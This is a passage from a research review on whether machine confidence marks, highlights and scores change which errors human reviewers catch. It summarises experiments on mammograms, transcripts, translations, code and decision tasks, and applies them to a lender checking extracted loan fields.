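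With reliable circles, people found 89% of circled targets and 42% of uncircled ones, compared with 63% of targets when there were no circles. They also answered sooner on images without a target, as the early-quitting explanation predicts. With unreliable circles, people found 84% of circled targets and 62% of uncircled ones, so most of the gain on circled targets remained, with almost no loss on uncircled ones.

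That last result complicates the view, drawn from the military experiments with cued targets, that *g* and *l* rise and fall together with trust. These participants looked at the circled area and then, it seems, kept searching. Still, the reliable circles were more useful overall because they covered many more targets. People with reliable circles found 78% of all targets, compared with 67% for people with unreliable ones.

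Every image that contained a T also had a circle somewhere, so an unmarked T always competed for attention with a mark on something else. The experiment therefore did not test the equivalent of an error in a lender's file with no flags.

The break-even formula makes it possible to compare these experiments, despite their different tasks.

| | Found without marks | Found if marked | Found if not marked | Targets marked | Break-even share |
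|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kunar and colleagues, one known cancer, 2% of images | 90% | 94% | 80% | 60% | 69% |
| Drew and colleagues, hard-to-find letters | 81% | 97% | 56% | 75% | 61% |
| Moher and colleagues, reliable circles | 63% | 89% | 42% | 75% | 45% |
| Moher and colleagues, unreliable circles | 63% | 84% | 62% | 25% | 5% |

As expected from the formula, the better people did without marks, the larger the share of targets the marks had to cover before they helped. That share varies widely across the rows. Flags that cover 60% of errors would do net harm by the first row, make almost no difference by the second, and help by the other two. A lender that doesn't know how well its own reviewers do without flags can't use any single published figure to determine whether flags would help.

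### Warnings and wording

If people rely too much on marks, an obvious remedy is to warn them. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested this in three experiments with about 40 people each. In each experiment, half the participants read about the benefits of the marks and half about their drawbacks.

A mild warning that the marks were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly had no measurable effect. The researchers then tried a much stronger warning, which said that the marks were often wrong and told people, partly in capital letters, to ignore them. People who read it missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. They did no better when there was no mark. When only 10% of the images contained a cancer, the strong warning didn't reduce misses,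 but it did reduce false reports of cancer.

The warning may have failed on images without marks because of its wording. It cautioned people against trusting the marks they saw, but left out how many cancers the software failed to mark. Similarly, a reviewer might be warned that flags are often false, when it would be more useful to know that 40% of errors have no flag. None of these experiments tested a warning that gave the share of errors left unmarked. Oracle's advice to review the output thoroughly is closer to the mild warning, so there is little reason to expect it to help much.

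Showing the marks only after readers have searched the image once may work better than a warning. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found fewer misses with this order.

Another possible cause is the mark itself, a bright shape that draws the eye. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports four experiments that replaced the mark with a line of text beside the mammogram. The text showed whether the software had found a suspected cancer, but not where. One in ten images contained a cancer, and the software was right about two thirds of these. The text was either definite ("Cancer Present") or tentative ("Cancer Likely"). In two experiments, it appeared only when the software had found a suspected cancer. In the other two, the remaining images also had a message, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely."

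Overall, people still missed more cancers when the software hadn't suspected one, so this kind of reliance doesn't require a shape that captures attention. The difference was larger when every image carried a message, apparently because an explicit all-clear reassures people more than no message does.

Some extraction products explicitly mark high-confidence fields. Thomson Reuters' SurePrep, for example, marks them in green. On this evidence, a lender would do better to leave those fields unmarked.

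Definitely worded messages produced a bigger gap in catch rate between flagged and unflagged cancers than tentative ones did. But readers missed the fewest cancers overall with a definite message that appeared only when the software flagged a cancer. The gap alone is a poor measure of harm, because it widens when readers catch more of the flagged cancers as well as when they miss more of the rest. Patterson and Kunar had no group without messages, so they could rank the four designs but couldn't tell whether any of them beats having no software.

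### Graded marks

These marks are all-or-nothing, but the software behind them usually computes a score with many levels. *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) describes earlier laboratory work on graded marks, whose color shows how likely each item is to be a target. Participants saw six patches of colored dots, picked the one most likely to be the target, and rated how sure they were. The target tended to be redder than the rest. In the all-or-nothing version, a gray ring surrounded any patch whose hidden score passed a threshold, which marked 90% of targets and 10% of other patches. In the graded version, every patch had a ring, and higher scores gave the ring a stronger turquoise color.

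People distinguished targets from other patches better with graded rings than with plain marks, and took no longer. The advantage was modest, and weaker in a second experiment that included a condition with rare targets. In a third experiment, people also did better when only items above the threshold had a graded color than they did with plain marks, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between this and grading every item.

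The reason grading can help is that a threshold throws information away. For a score *s*, the odds that a value is wrong are

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)}{P(\text{right} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{p(s \mid \text{wrong})}{p(s \mid \text{right})}$$

The last fraction shows how much more common that score is among wrong values than among right ones. A reviewer who sees the score can, in principle, use the fraction for that field, while one who sees only flags has to use one average for all flagged fields and another for all unflagged ones.

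In the loan example, every unflagged field looks equally safe, with a 0.84% chance of being wrong. But suppose 1,000 of the 19,000 unflagged fields score just above the threshold and contain 60 of the 160 errors. Their error rate is 6%, compared with about 0.56% for the other 18,000. Graded colors would let a reviewer with a little spare time check those 1,000 first and find about one error per 17 fields, instead of the one per 119 the reviewer would find by using flags alone and choosing at random from all 19,000.

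Grading doesn't help reviewers catch an error that has a very high score. If the after-tax income is wrong but has a score of 0.95, it will have the same reassuring color as the correct values around it. The dot experiments measured how well people distinguished targets overall, and didn't separately report how often they missed targets with low scores. They therefore show that people can use graded information, but not that grading reduces attentional narrowing.

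The experiments also gave grading favorable conditions. The hidden score was independent of the color that people could see, so the person and the software each had information the other lacked. An extraction score that drops mainly for smudged digits would add much less, because reviewers can see the smudges too. Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit alert with a middle level brought no benefit, which is another reason for caution.

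Du-Crow and colleagues tested software that shows its marks only on request. Lay people searched synthetic images for clusters of tiny specks. When they clicked on a suspicious spot that the software had marked, it showed a colored circle and a score from 1 to 100. This made no significant difference to the share of clusters they found, which was 67.3% without the software and 65.7% with it. They also looked at about 65% of the image in both conditions. Marks that stay hidden until the viewer has noticed something can't draw attention away from the rest of the image, but they also can't reveal a target the viewer has overlooked.

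The higher the score, the more often people accepted the software's suggestion. When they clicked on a spot and no circle appeared, they typically reported a target there only 1% to 4% of the time. Most of those spots were probably harmless, so people may have been right not to report them, but the low rate suggests how much the absence of a mark can influence their decisions.

In a further experiment, the researchers added a score from 1 to 10 for the whole image. Viewing time followed this score closely. People spent over 10% longer on images that scored above 5 and at least 5% less on those that scored below 4. They also made more false reports on high-scoring images. A risk score at the top of each loan file might therefore shift reviewers' attention between files, just as flags shift it between fields.

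### Recent eye tracking with radiologists

Most of this evidence comes from lay people, and experts might be less influenced by the marks. Kunar and Watson cite an older study in which eight radiologists found fewer abnormalities in unmarked areas. There is little newer research, and its results are mixed.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers arranged boxes on the images to match 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and presented them as the output of an AI system with that performance. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same images without boxes.

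On images where the box was correct, the radiologists looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs with boxes than without, and took nearly five seconds longer. Drew and colleagues saw the opposite. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast the chest X-ray result with a mammogram study by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers with AI support looked at less of the breast but were more accurate. The chest X-ray analysis left out images where the software had missed something, so it can't show how people search in those cases. All three radiologists also read with boxes first, so they may have been less thorough the second time.

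The catch rates are more informative. The percentages that Matsumoto and colleagues report imply these counts:

| | Marked nodules found, of 96 | Unmarked nodules found, of 24 | All found, of 120 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Radiologist 1, without boxes | 67 | 14 | 81 |
| Radiologist 1, with boxes | 80 | 17 | 97 |
| Radiologist 2, without boxes | 79 | 16 | 95 |
| Radiologist 2, with boxes | 95 | 2 | 97 |
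| Radiologist 3, without boxes | 61 | 11 | 72 |
| Radiologist 3, with boxes | 82 | 13 | 95 |

With the boxes, two of the radiologists found many more marked nodules and no fewer unmarked ones. Radiologist 2 found 16 more marked nodules but 14 fewer unmarked ones. This reader's judgments agreed with the boxes on about 95% of all the images, which is close to simply following them. Boxes can therefore still cause trained readers to miss more unmarked nodules, and the increase can be very large, but three readers are too few to show how common this is.

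Radiologist 2's total hardly changed, because the boxes covered 80% of the nodules and this reader's break-even share was about 78%. If flags covered only 60% of errors, the same changes in catch rate would lead to about 53 more missed errors in the lender's 1,000 files. The lender could detect such a reviewer by planting known errors in unflagged fields and tracking each person's results separately.

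## Highlighted words: what proofreaders miss where there is no highlight

Proofreading a machine's transcript is closer to reviewing a loan file than searching an X-ray is, because the proofreader and the loan reviewer both read what software has filled in and look for mistakes, many of which look plausible. The closest test of the lender's question is Vertanen and Kristensson's *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008). Sixteen people dictated short news passages and then looked for the speech recognizer's mistakes, sometimes with doubtful words underlined in red and sometimes without.

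### Red underlining in dictated text

For each stretch of speech, the recognizer kept a list of competing words, with probabilities that added up to 1. The winning word's probability was its confidence score. The list could also include "no word here", so the system could also score places where it might have dropped a word, and it showed these as underlined gaps. Lower scores got a deeper red underline. Above 0.9 the line was almost too pale to see, so 0.9 was in effect the threshold for a flag.

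Each person dictated 20 passages with underlining and 20 without, each about 20 words long. The software hid the original passage before showing the transcript, so people had to rely on memory and on whether the sentence made sense. They clicked every word they thought was wrong, and the software corrected it if it was. The recognizer's error rate was 8.5%.

| | Found without underlining | Found with underlining | Change | *p* |
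|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors scored 0.9 or lower (underlined) | 81% | 92% | +11 points | .001 |
| Errors scored above 0.9 (not underlined) | 82% | 71% | −11 points | .085 |
| All errors | 81% | 84% | +3 points | .388 |

The top two rows suggest that underlining changed which errors people found, and that the gain and the loss mostly canceled out, leaving almost no difference in the bottom row. Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that people trusted the underlining and stopped checking the other words. *SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes similar highlights for AI-written text, also warns that readers may infer that someone has checked the unhighlighted part.

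With a gain and a loss of 11 points each, the break-even flag recall is 50%. The actual recall follows from the averages. If underlining covered a share *r* of the errors, then

$$84 = 92\,r + 71\,(1-r)$$

which gives *r* ≈ 0.62. At that recall, the formula predicts an overall improvement of about 2.6 points, close to the 3 points in the table. The loan example assumed changes of the same size and a flag recall of 60%, so its small benefit (71 missed errors instead of 80) is about what this experiment would predict for a lender.

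Underlining didn't save time. People took 9.7 seconds per passage with it and 9.0 without. They also didn't click indiscriminately on red words, clicking on correct words 4.1 times on average with underlining and 5.4 times without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this experiment provides no evidence that flags lead people to change values that are already right.

### How firm the loss is

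The gain on underlined errors is solid for this task, but the loss on the others is only suggestive. If underlining had no effect on those other errors, a difference this large would occur about one time in 12. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 17 points for the gain. For the other errors, the interval runs from a loss of about 24 points to a slight improvement. The break-even recall of 50% is therefore very uncertain. With the gain held at 11 points, it would rise to 69% if the loss were 24 points and fall to zero if there were no loss.

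Vertanen and Kristensson also split the errors into two groups only after they found no overall benefit and wanted to know why. A pattern found this way needs a second experiment to confirm it.

Such an experiment would have to be larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

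unflagged errors. For a fall from 82% to 71%, that is about 230. The 2008 experiment had roughly 6,400 words in each condition, and so about 540 errors, of which some 210 had no visible underlining. That would be nearly enough if every error were an independent test.

But errors checked by the same person aren't independent, because a careless reader misses many of them. If different people work in the two conditions, the number needed grows by a factor of

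$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

where *m* is the number of unflagged errors each person sees and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same person. With 13 errors per person, as in this experiment, even a low correlation of 0.05 raises the requirement from 230 to about 370. Vertanen and Kristensson avoided part of this problem by testing everyone in both conditions, since a careless reader is then careless in both. People can still differ in how much they trust the underlining, as the three radiologists did with boxes on chest X-rays.

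The lender in the loan example has 160 unflagged errors per 1,000 files. To detect the same fall, it would need about 1,440 files reviewed with flags and another 1,440 without, or about 2,300 of each after the adjustment for clustering. It would also need an independent way to find every error. The test would take much less work if the lender planted known errors in unflagged fields.

### Other studies of transcripts

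Before this experiment, Endo, Ward and Terada (2002), in *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, had proposed highlighting doubtful words in dictated text and adding a command that moves the cursor to the next suspect word, much like the Enter key in Thomson Reuters' SurePrep. They wrote that simple experiments suggested these functions could be valuable.

Other early results were less encouraging. Vertanen and Kristensson describe a study by Suhm and colleagues in which highlighting did not change how fast people corrected a transcript. The recognizer in that study got 25% of words wrong, and Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that with so much highlighted, people ignored the marks and checked everything. Later work cites a study of voicemail transcripts by Burke and colleagues for a small gain in accuracy, but Vertanen and Kristensson point out that the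 study never compared highlighted text with plain text.

In *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues had nine people, ranging from skilled transcribers to crowd workers, correct automatic transcripts of TED talks. One version of the interface also showed the automatic transcript above the text box, with words shaded from black to red as confidence fell. After correction, 13.4% of words were wrong with the shading and 13.1% without it, a difference that was not significant. However, people worked only on passages that the system already considered doubtful, where about one word in five was wrong, and shading adds little when the whole passage is suspect.

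Sperber and colleagues also had people retype every word with the shaded transcript still in view. This should prevent skipping, because people have to deal with each word. Retyping gave better results than correction in passages where more than about 20% to 30% of words were wrong, but slightly worse results on average, and it took about twice as long. The lender in the loan example would have little reason to try it, since only 2% of its fields are wrong.

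Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, tested a version of flagging for people who can't look at a screen. A synthetic voice read speech recognition transcripts aloud, and 48 people judged whether they contained mistakes. They were right 80% of the time at normal speed, 76% when the voice was always slow, and 85% when it slowed down only for low-confidence sentences. When a warning beep came before those sentences, they were right 79% of the time. Only the difference between 85% and 76% was statistically significant.

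If selective slowing does work better than a beep, that may be partly because it makes the doubtful sentence easier to check as well as drawing attention to it. A review screen could do the same by enlarging the source image beside each flagged field. The experiment produced too few errors to show whether people missed more of them in sentences played at normal speed.

### How many errors the highlights cover

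Speech recognition has changed a lot since 2008, and better recognizers might also produce confidence scores that identify errors more reliably. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested this in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. They ran 90 three-minute English recordings through each of nine modern recognizers, including OpenAI's Whisper and systems from Amazon and Google, and compared the confidence scores with the actual errors.

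Flag recall, the share of wrong words that were highlighted, ranged from 36% to 64% across the recognizers. Precision, the share of highlighted words that were wrong, ranged from 41% to 55%. Five recognizers had a recall above the 50% break-even point from the 2008 experiment, two were level with it and two were below it. If highlighting raised the catch rate by 11 points for highlighted errors and lowered it by 11 points for the rest, as it did in that experiment, the best recognizer's highlights would raise the overall catch rate by about 3 points and the worst one's would lower it by about 3.

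Even these figures are too favorable, because Kuhn and colleagues picked the best threshold for each transcript after seeing where the errors were, which nobody can do in practice. They also had to leave out words the recognizer missed, because a missing word has no score. Judging by the average error rates, missing words made up roughly 18% of all errors. Counting them would lower the average recall from 52% to about 43%, which is below the break-even point.

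Extraction systems can have the same gap. OCBC bank's prompt told the model to leave out any field absent from the page, so a field the model overlooked would have no value and no confidence score. A lender that measures flag recall only on filled-in fields will overestimate it.

Kuhn and colleagues then had 36 native German speakers correct three Whisper transcripts, in which about 6% of words were wrong. Participants edited while the recording played, without replaying it. They corrected one transcript without highlights, one with a balanced threshold that highlighted about 4% of words, and one with a high threshold that highlighted 13% to 21%.

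The corrections reduced the error rate by 47% without highlights, 48% with the balanced threshold and 45% with the high one, so highlighting made no significant difference. Time was short, and highlights should help most when people can't check everything. But based on the 2008 experiment, we would also expect no average change at a recall near 50%.

With the balanced threshold, the odds that a person changed a highlighted error were 2.64 times the odds for an unhighlighted one. If highlights covered half the errors, people would have changed about 60% of the highlighted errors and 36% of the others. This gap doesn't measure how much highlighting helped with the first group or hurt with the second, because both come from the highlighted transcript. Low-confidence errors may be easier to notice, for instance because they turn a sentence into nonsense, so people might have corrected them more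 often than other errors even without highlights. A comparison with the same kinds of error in the plain transcript would settle this, but Kuhn and colleagues don't report one.

With the high threshold, the odds ratio was only 1.31 and no longer statistically significant. People rated these highlights as too frequent and mostly wrong. This fits the earlier suggestion that raising the threshold could make people take less notice of flags. Of the 16 people who commented on the highlighting, 10 found it irritating and 7 started to ignore it after a while.

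### Professional translators

All the transcript studies used flags made by software, so bad flags could explain their disappointing results. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by including highlights based on human judgment. In its main comparison, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of English medical abstracts and social media posts, 12 working in Italian and 12 in Dutch.

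In each language, three translators worked without highlights, and three worked with each of three kinds of highlight. The first kind was human-made and marked text that at least two of three other translators had changed. The second came from a model trained on people's error annotations. The third was based on the translation model's own uncertainty, measured by how much its word probabilities varied over ten runs with parts of the network randomly switched off.

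The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as altered numbers, reversed meanings and wrong acronyms. These resemble errors in a form because the sentence still reads well, so the translator has to compare it with the source to find the error. Other translators then marked the errors that remained in a sample of the finished work.

| | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
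|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No highlights | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Human-made highlights | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Highlights from trained model | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Highlights from model's own uncertainty | 60% | 42 | 18 |

Translators corrected more of the planted errors with each of the three kinds of highlight than without. One of the six translators without highlights fixed a pair of swapped numbers, while two to four did in each of the other groups. The results for overall quality were inconsistent. Translators with human-made highlights left far fewer major errors in Italian but more in Dutch, and the reverse was true for highlights based on the model's uncertainty. Each figure in the two right-hand columns is an average over three people, so differences between individuals could easily produce this pattern.

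No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Most also said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results for the planted errors suggest the highlights did help. A lender therefore shouldn't rely on its reviewers' opinions to decide whether flags work.

Sarti and colleagues don't report a separate catch rate for unhighlighted errors, but their results for individual planted errors include four cases in which a set of highlights missed the error in both languages. In three of them, translators working with those highlights corrected the error more often than translators without highlights (58% against 0%, 25% against 0%, and 33% against 17%). In the other, they corrected it less often (50% against 100%).

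These results show no sign of attentional narrowing, though each percentage comes from only six people. The first two cases also concern the same wrong acronym, which appeared in the same passage as a second planted acronym error. That second error was highlighted in one of the two languages, and a translator who noticed it would probably have noticed the first. Similarly, a flag on one field might lead a reviewer to an error in a closely related one, such as the address below a misread employer's name.

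The translators' edits are a larger but less direct measure. For each set of highlights, the researchers compared how much of the text outside the highlights translators changed when they could see the highlights and when they couldn't. In social media posts, the Dutch translators changed 7% to 11% of this text with highlights and 15% to 17% without. The Italian translators changed more with highlights (13% to 18%) than without (4% to 7%). The medical texts had the same pattern.

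Alone, the Dutch result suggests attentional narrowing, but the Italian result suggests that highlights made people more suspicious of the whole text. Sarti and colleagues think cultural differences may contribute. The people working without highlights may also have edited unusually heavily in Dutch, where they changed 14% of the text, and unusually lightly in Italian, where they changed 5%. Edits are also a poor measure of caught errors, because translators often change wording that is awkward but not wrong.

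Reviewers' attention could widen again if they notice errors that the highlights missed. One translator who noticed such errors reported "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence." This can happen only if reviewers find such errors often enough, and in the loan example only one unflagged field in 119 is wrong.

### Highlighting what a person would change

Token probability may also be the wrong basis for choosing which words to highlight. A model can give a word a low probability because several other words would do equally well. When a model writes code, for example, it may give a variable's name a low probability because there are many good names.

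*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing what to highlight in code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. Thirty programmers each had three faulty programs to fix, with up to 10 minutes per program. One program had no highlights. Another had highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694. The third had highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. To find these, the researchers had other programmers edit the same code and marked whatever at least four out of six changed. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of text.

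| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average time, minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed by the finished code | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens, changed without highlights | – | 23% | 47% |

People worked significantly faster with highlights on likely edits than with highlights based on token probability, but the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Highlighting low-probability tokens raised the share of those tokens that people changed by 3 points, compared with 18 points for likely edits. People evidently respond more to a highlight when they can see a reason to change what it marks.

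People in the study also seem to have edited the rest of the code about as much whether or not likely edits were highlighted. People with highlights left 87.1% of the other tokens alone, while people without highlights left 79.3% alone. This difference is not evidence of narrowing, because the second figure covers all tokens, including the ones most in need of a change. An estimate from the published averages puts it at roughly 87% for the same other tokens, but this is rough because the mix of tasks differed between conditions.

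One of the programs also contained an unhighlighted error. The likely-edit highlights marked a single stray zero, and deleting it was enough to pass every test, but the code would still fail in one unusual case. Three of nine people with these highlights submitted the program with the unhighlighted error, compared with three of ten who had token-probability highlights and two of eleven with no highlights. These groups are far too small to show a difference. Those who missed the error with likely-edit highlights took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for those who missed it with no highlights, which Vasconcelos and colleagues mention as a possible sign of overreliance.

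For extracted data, a low token probability can likewise reflect a choice between formats, such as "$5,800" and "5800.00," when the amount is certain. A lender with records of past corrections could train a model to predict which fields reviewers will change, and flag those. But the model would learn only from errors that reviewers caught. If reviewers have never noticed after-tax incomes entered as before-tax ones, the model would rate those fields as safe and flag mostly the errors that people already find. Fully rechecked files would make better training data.

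Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to an ideal case because they based their highlights on how people fixed the same programs. Most real systems have to predict errors in documents they have never seen. Highlights based on a model's own uncertainty have had disappointing results elsewhere too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), word-level highlights in AI answers to medical questions made no significant difference to people's accuracy.

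### Form fields and extracted records

No published experiment seems to measure how many flagged and unflagged errors people catch when they review extracted form fields with and without flags. One may exist in a company's internal files or in less accessible literature. Until one appears, any estimate for a lender has to come from experiments on words, code and images.

Highlighting uncertain text is common. IBM's *Confidence levels*, for example, explains that Datacap software colors a field yellow if any character in it scores below the top confidence level of 10. Excessive highlighting is also a familiar problem. *CEB Projects* describes a system for copying data from biomedical articles that highlighted so many correct words that operators wasted time tabbing through them. The developers added specialized word lists to reduce the number of highlights. Reducing highlights makes the checking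 less tiresome, but it doesn't show which errors operators miss in words that aren't highlighted.

The closest user study on forms is *OmniFill* (2023), which tested a tool that suggests entries for form fields. Sixteen people received suggestions to change a phone number from one wrong format to another, and 15 accepted at least one. Some may have accepted it as a step toward the right format and finished the correction themselves. Many participants also said they would notice obvious mistakes but might not notice if the tool filled in the wrong information. The study didn't compare flagged with unflagged fields, but it suggests that people easily miss wrong entries that look plausible.

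Projects that digitize historical records come closer to the lender's task, though they usually aim to produce good data rather than test reviewers. In *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data*, Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues (2023) had people check the 90,000 occupation codes with the lowest confidence, out of 2.3 million from Norway's 1950 census, so the reviewers never handled unflagged codes.

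In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), two people corrected data extracted from a set of historical guides, using a screen that highlighted fields where versions disagreed. Of the 13,595 fields, only 991 needed correction at the last stage. Reviewers also independently checked 60 of the fields that the system had accepted because the versions agreed, and found no errors.

If a check of 60 fields finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%. In the loan example, where 160 unflagged fields are wrong, a lender that checked 60 unflagged fields at random would find no errors about 60% of the time. It would need to check roughly 355 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

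The loss from flags could be larger or smaller than 11 points in form fields, because they differ from running text. A wrong word often spoils its sentence, so a proofreader can notice it while reading for sense, even in a part of the text that seems safe. A reviewer can notice a wrong income only by comparing it with the pay stub. That could make the loss larger, because reviewers are tempted to skip the comparison when a field has no flag. But if reviewers seldom make the comparison even on forms that don't use flags, the loss could be smaller.

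## Displayed scores: do they change when people accept the machine's answer?

A review screen can show a score beside every value instead of highlighting some of them, as ServiceNow's product does. A reviewer who sees 97% beside a monthly income has to decide whether to accept the income or check it against the pay stub. Most experiments on displayed scores use a simpler task, in which a person answers a question, sees the machine's answer with or without a score, and then gives a final answer.

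### Agreement, timing and accuracy

These experiments measure how often people agree with the machine, whether they agree more when it is right than when it is wrong, and how accurate their final answers are. Displayed scores can improve one of these without improving the others.

Let *a* be the share of questions that the machine gets right, *R* the share of its right answers that people accept, and *W* the share of its wrong answers that they accept. On yes-or-no questions, where anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one,

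$$\text{agreement} = aR + (1-a)W$$

$$\text{accuracy} = aR + (1-a)(1-W)$$

Suppose the machine is right 75% of the time. Without scores, people accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With scores, they accept 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Agreement falls from 82.5% to 67.5%, and people tell right answers from wrong ones much better. But accuracy stays at 77.5%, because rejecting more right answers cancels the benefit of halving their overreliance on wrong ones.

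For a loan reviewer, *W* is the share of wrong values they accept, so the catch rate is 1 − *W*. Overall agreement is almost useless for estimating *W*, because when 2% of fields are wrong, as in the loan example, a careful reviewer accepts about 98% of values and a reviewer who never checks accepts 100%.

### Better timing without better accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight of the person's characteristics, such as age and occupation, and how many people out of 10 with each characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. They made their own prediction and then chose whether to submit it or the model's. Half also saw the model's confidence score, worded as how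 many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The scores were well calibrated, and the researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

Without scores, people switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever the model's confidence. With scores, they switched more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared when people decided whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction. So the scores helped people choose when to rely on the model, at least as judged by the model's confidence.

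Final accuracy didn't improve significantly. When the model's confidence was high, people had usually reached the same answer already, so there were few disagreements that the scores could help resolve. When its confidence was low, the cases were hard for people too. On their own, people were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate in every confidence band.

People did worse than the model in every band, so anyone going by the scores alone could do no better than accept every answer. Even if people had been right 65% of the time in every band, the scores could not have helped much. If the model was right on 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of cases in the five bands, its average was 75%. The best way to use the scores would have been to overrule the model only in the lowest band, which would have raised accuracy to 77%.

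### Overall accuracy can matter more than the score

Zhang and colleagues' participants saw scores across the whole range. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) ran a larger experiment in which each person saw only high scores (80% to 100%) or only low ones (50% to 80%), and the scores had much less influence. The 1,224 participants predicted whether speed daters would want to see their date again. The researchers told some people that the model had been 60% accurate in earlier tests and told others that it had been 90% accurate. After 20 cases, people learned its accuracy on those cases, which was either 55% or 95%.

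Higher scores made people think the model was more likely to be right. Among those whose model was right on 55% of the first 20 cases, this belief rose by about 7 percentage points. But the evidence that they acted on it was weak. In Rechkemmer and Yin's supplement, scores had no significant effect on agreement (*p* = .16) or on switching after a disagreement (*p* = .08). Raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% significantly increased agreement, by 2.9 points, and switching, by 5.5. Once people had learned the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, it generally influenced them more than the scores did.

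This may be a problem for a lender, whose reviewers see mostly high scores and mostly correct values. If the machine's track record outweighs individual scores, a somewhat lower score on one field may not prompt the reviewer to open the document.

High displayed confidence can also make people less likely to accept the machine's answer. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, each with a verdict from a supposed lie detector. The more confident the verdict, the further people's judgments departed from it, especially when it called the account a lie. The researchers suggest that people overrated their own ability to spot lies and were reluctant to accuse anyone. A reviewer checking a system's claim that a pay stub is forged might share that reluctance, but one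 copying income figures has little reason to.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted, more right ones rejected

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, compared when people accepted the model's answer with whether that answer was right. They used the same income task with 94 people, 50 of whom saw scores. The model was right on nine of the ten cases where it was more confident and six of the other ten, or 15 of 20 overall.

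People who saw scores accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no scores. Ma and colleagues suggest that the scores reminded people that the model was uncertain, which made them trust it less overall. With three right answers for every wrong one, a one-point rise in the share of right answers rejected cancels a three-point fall in the share of wrong answers accepted.

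In the loan example, right values outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If reviewers replaced just 1% of the right values with wrong ones, they would create 196 new errors, and overreliance would have to fall by 49 percentage points to offset them. But unlike the income guessers, a reviewer who doubts a correct income can check it against the pay stub, so excessive doubt mostly wastes time.

A recent experiment with law school admission questions may show the same trade-off. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people ten of these questions with answers from GPT-5, six of them right. People who saw only the answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the model's probability for each option accepted 55% and corrected 35%. Their final accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 48.5%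 for people who saw only the answers. Each group had 20 people, and differences this small could be due to chance, but both groups did worse than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

People who saw an explanation written by the model did far better, with 72.5% accuracy. They accepted more right answers (89%) and corrected more wrong ones (47.5%). Readers can check an explanation against the logic question, which they can't do with a probability. But that can't be the whole reason, since explanations written by human experts brought accuracy to only 55.5%.

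In a separate test with visual puzzles, none of the extra information made a significant difference. People who saw probabilities did best among the groups with AI help, getting 60.5% right, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answer.

### Scores for an answer, a step or a word

A score can cover a whole answer or part of one. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compares three ways of showing uncertainty in an experiment with 192 people, 48 in each of four groups. Nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine. They answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, which answered four of them correctly. The first group saw no scores. The second saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with a score on each.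 The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
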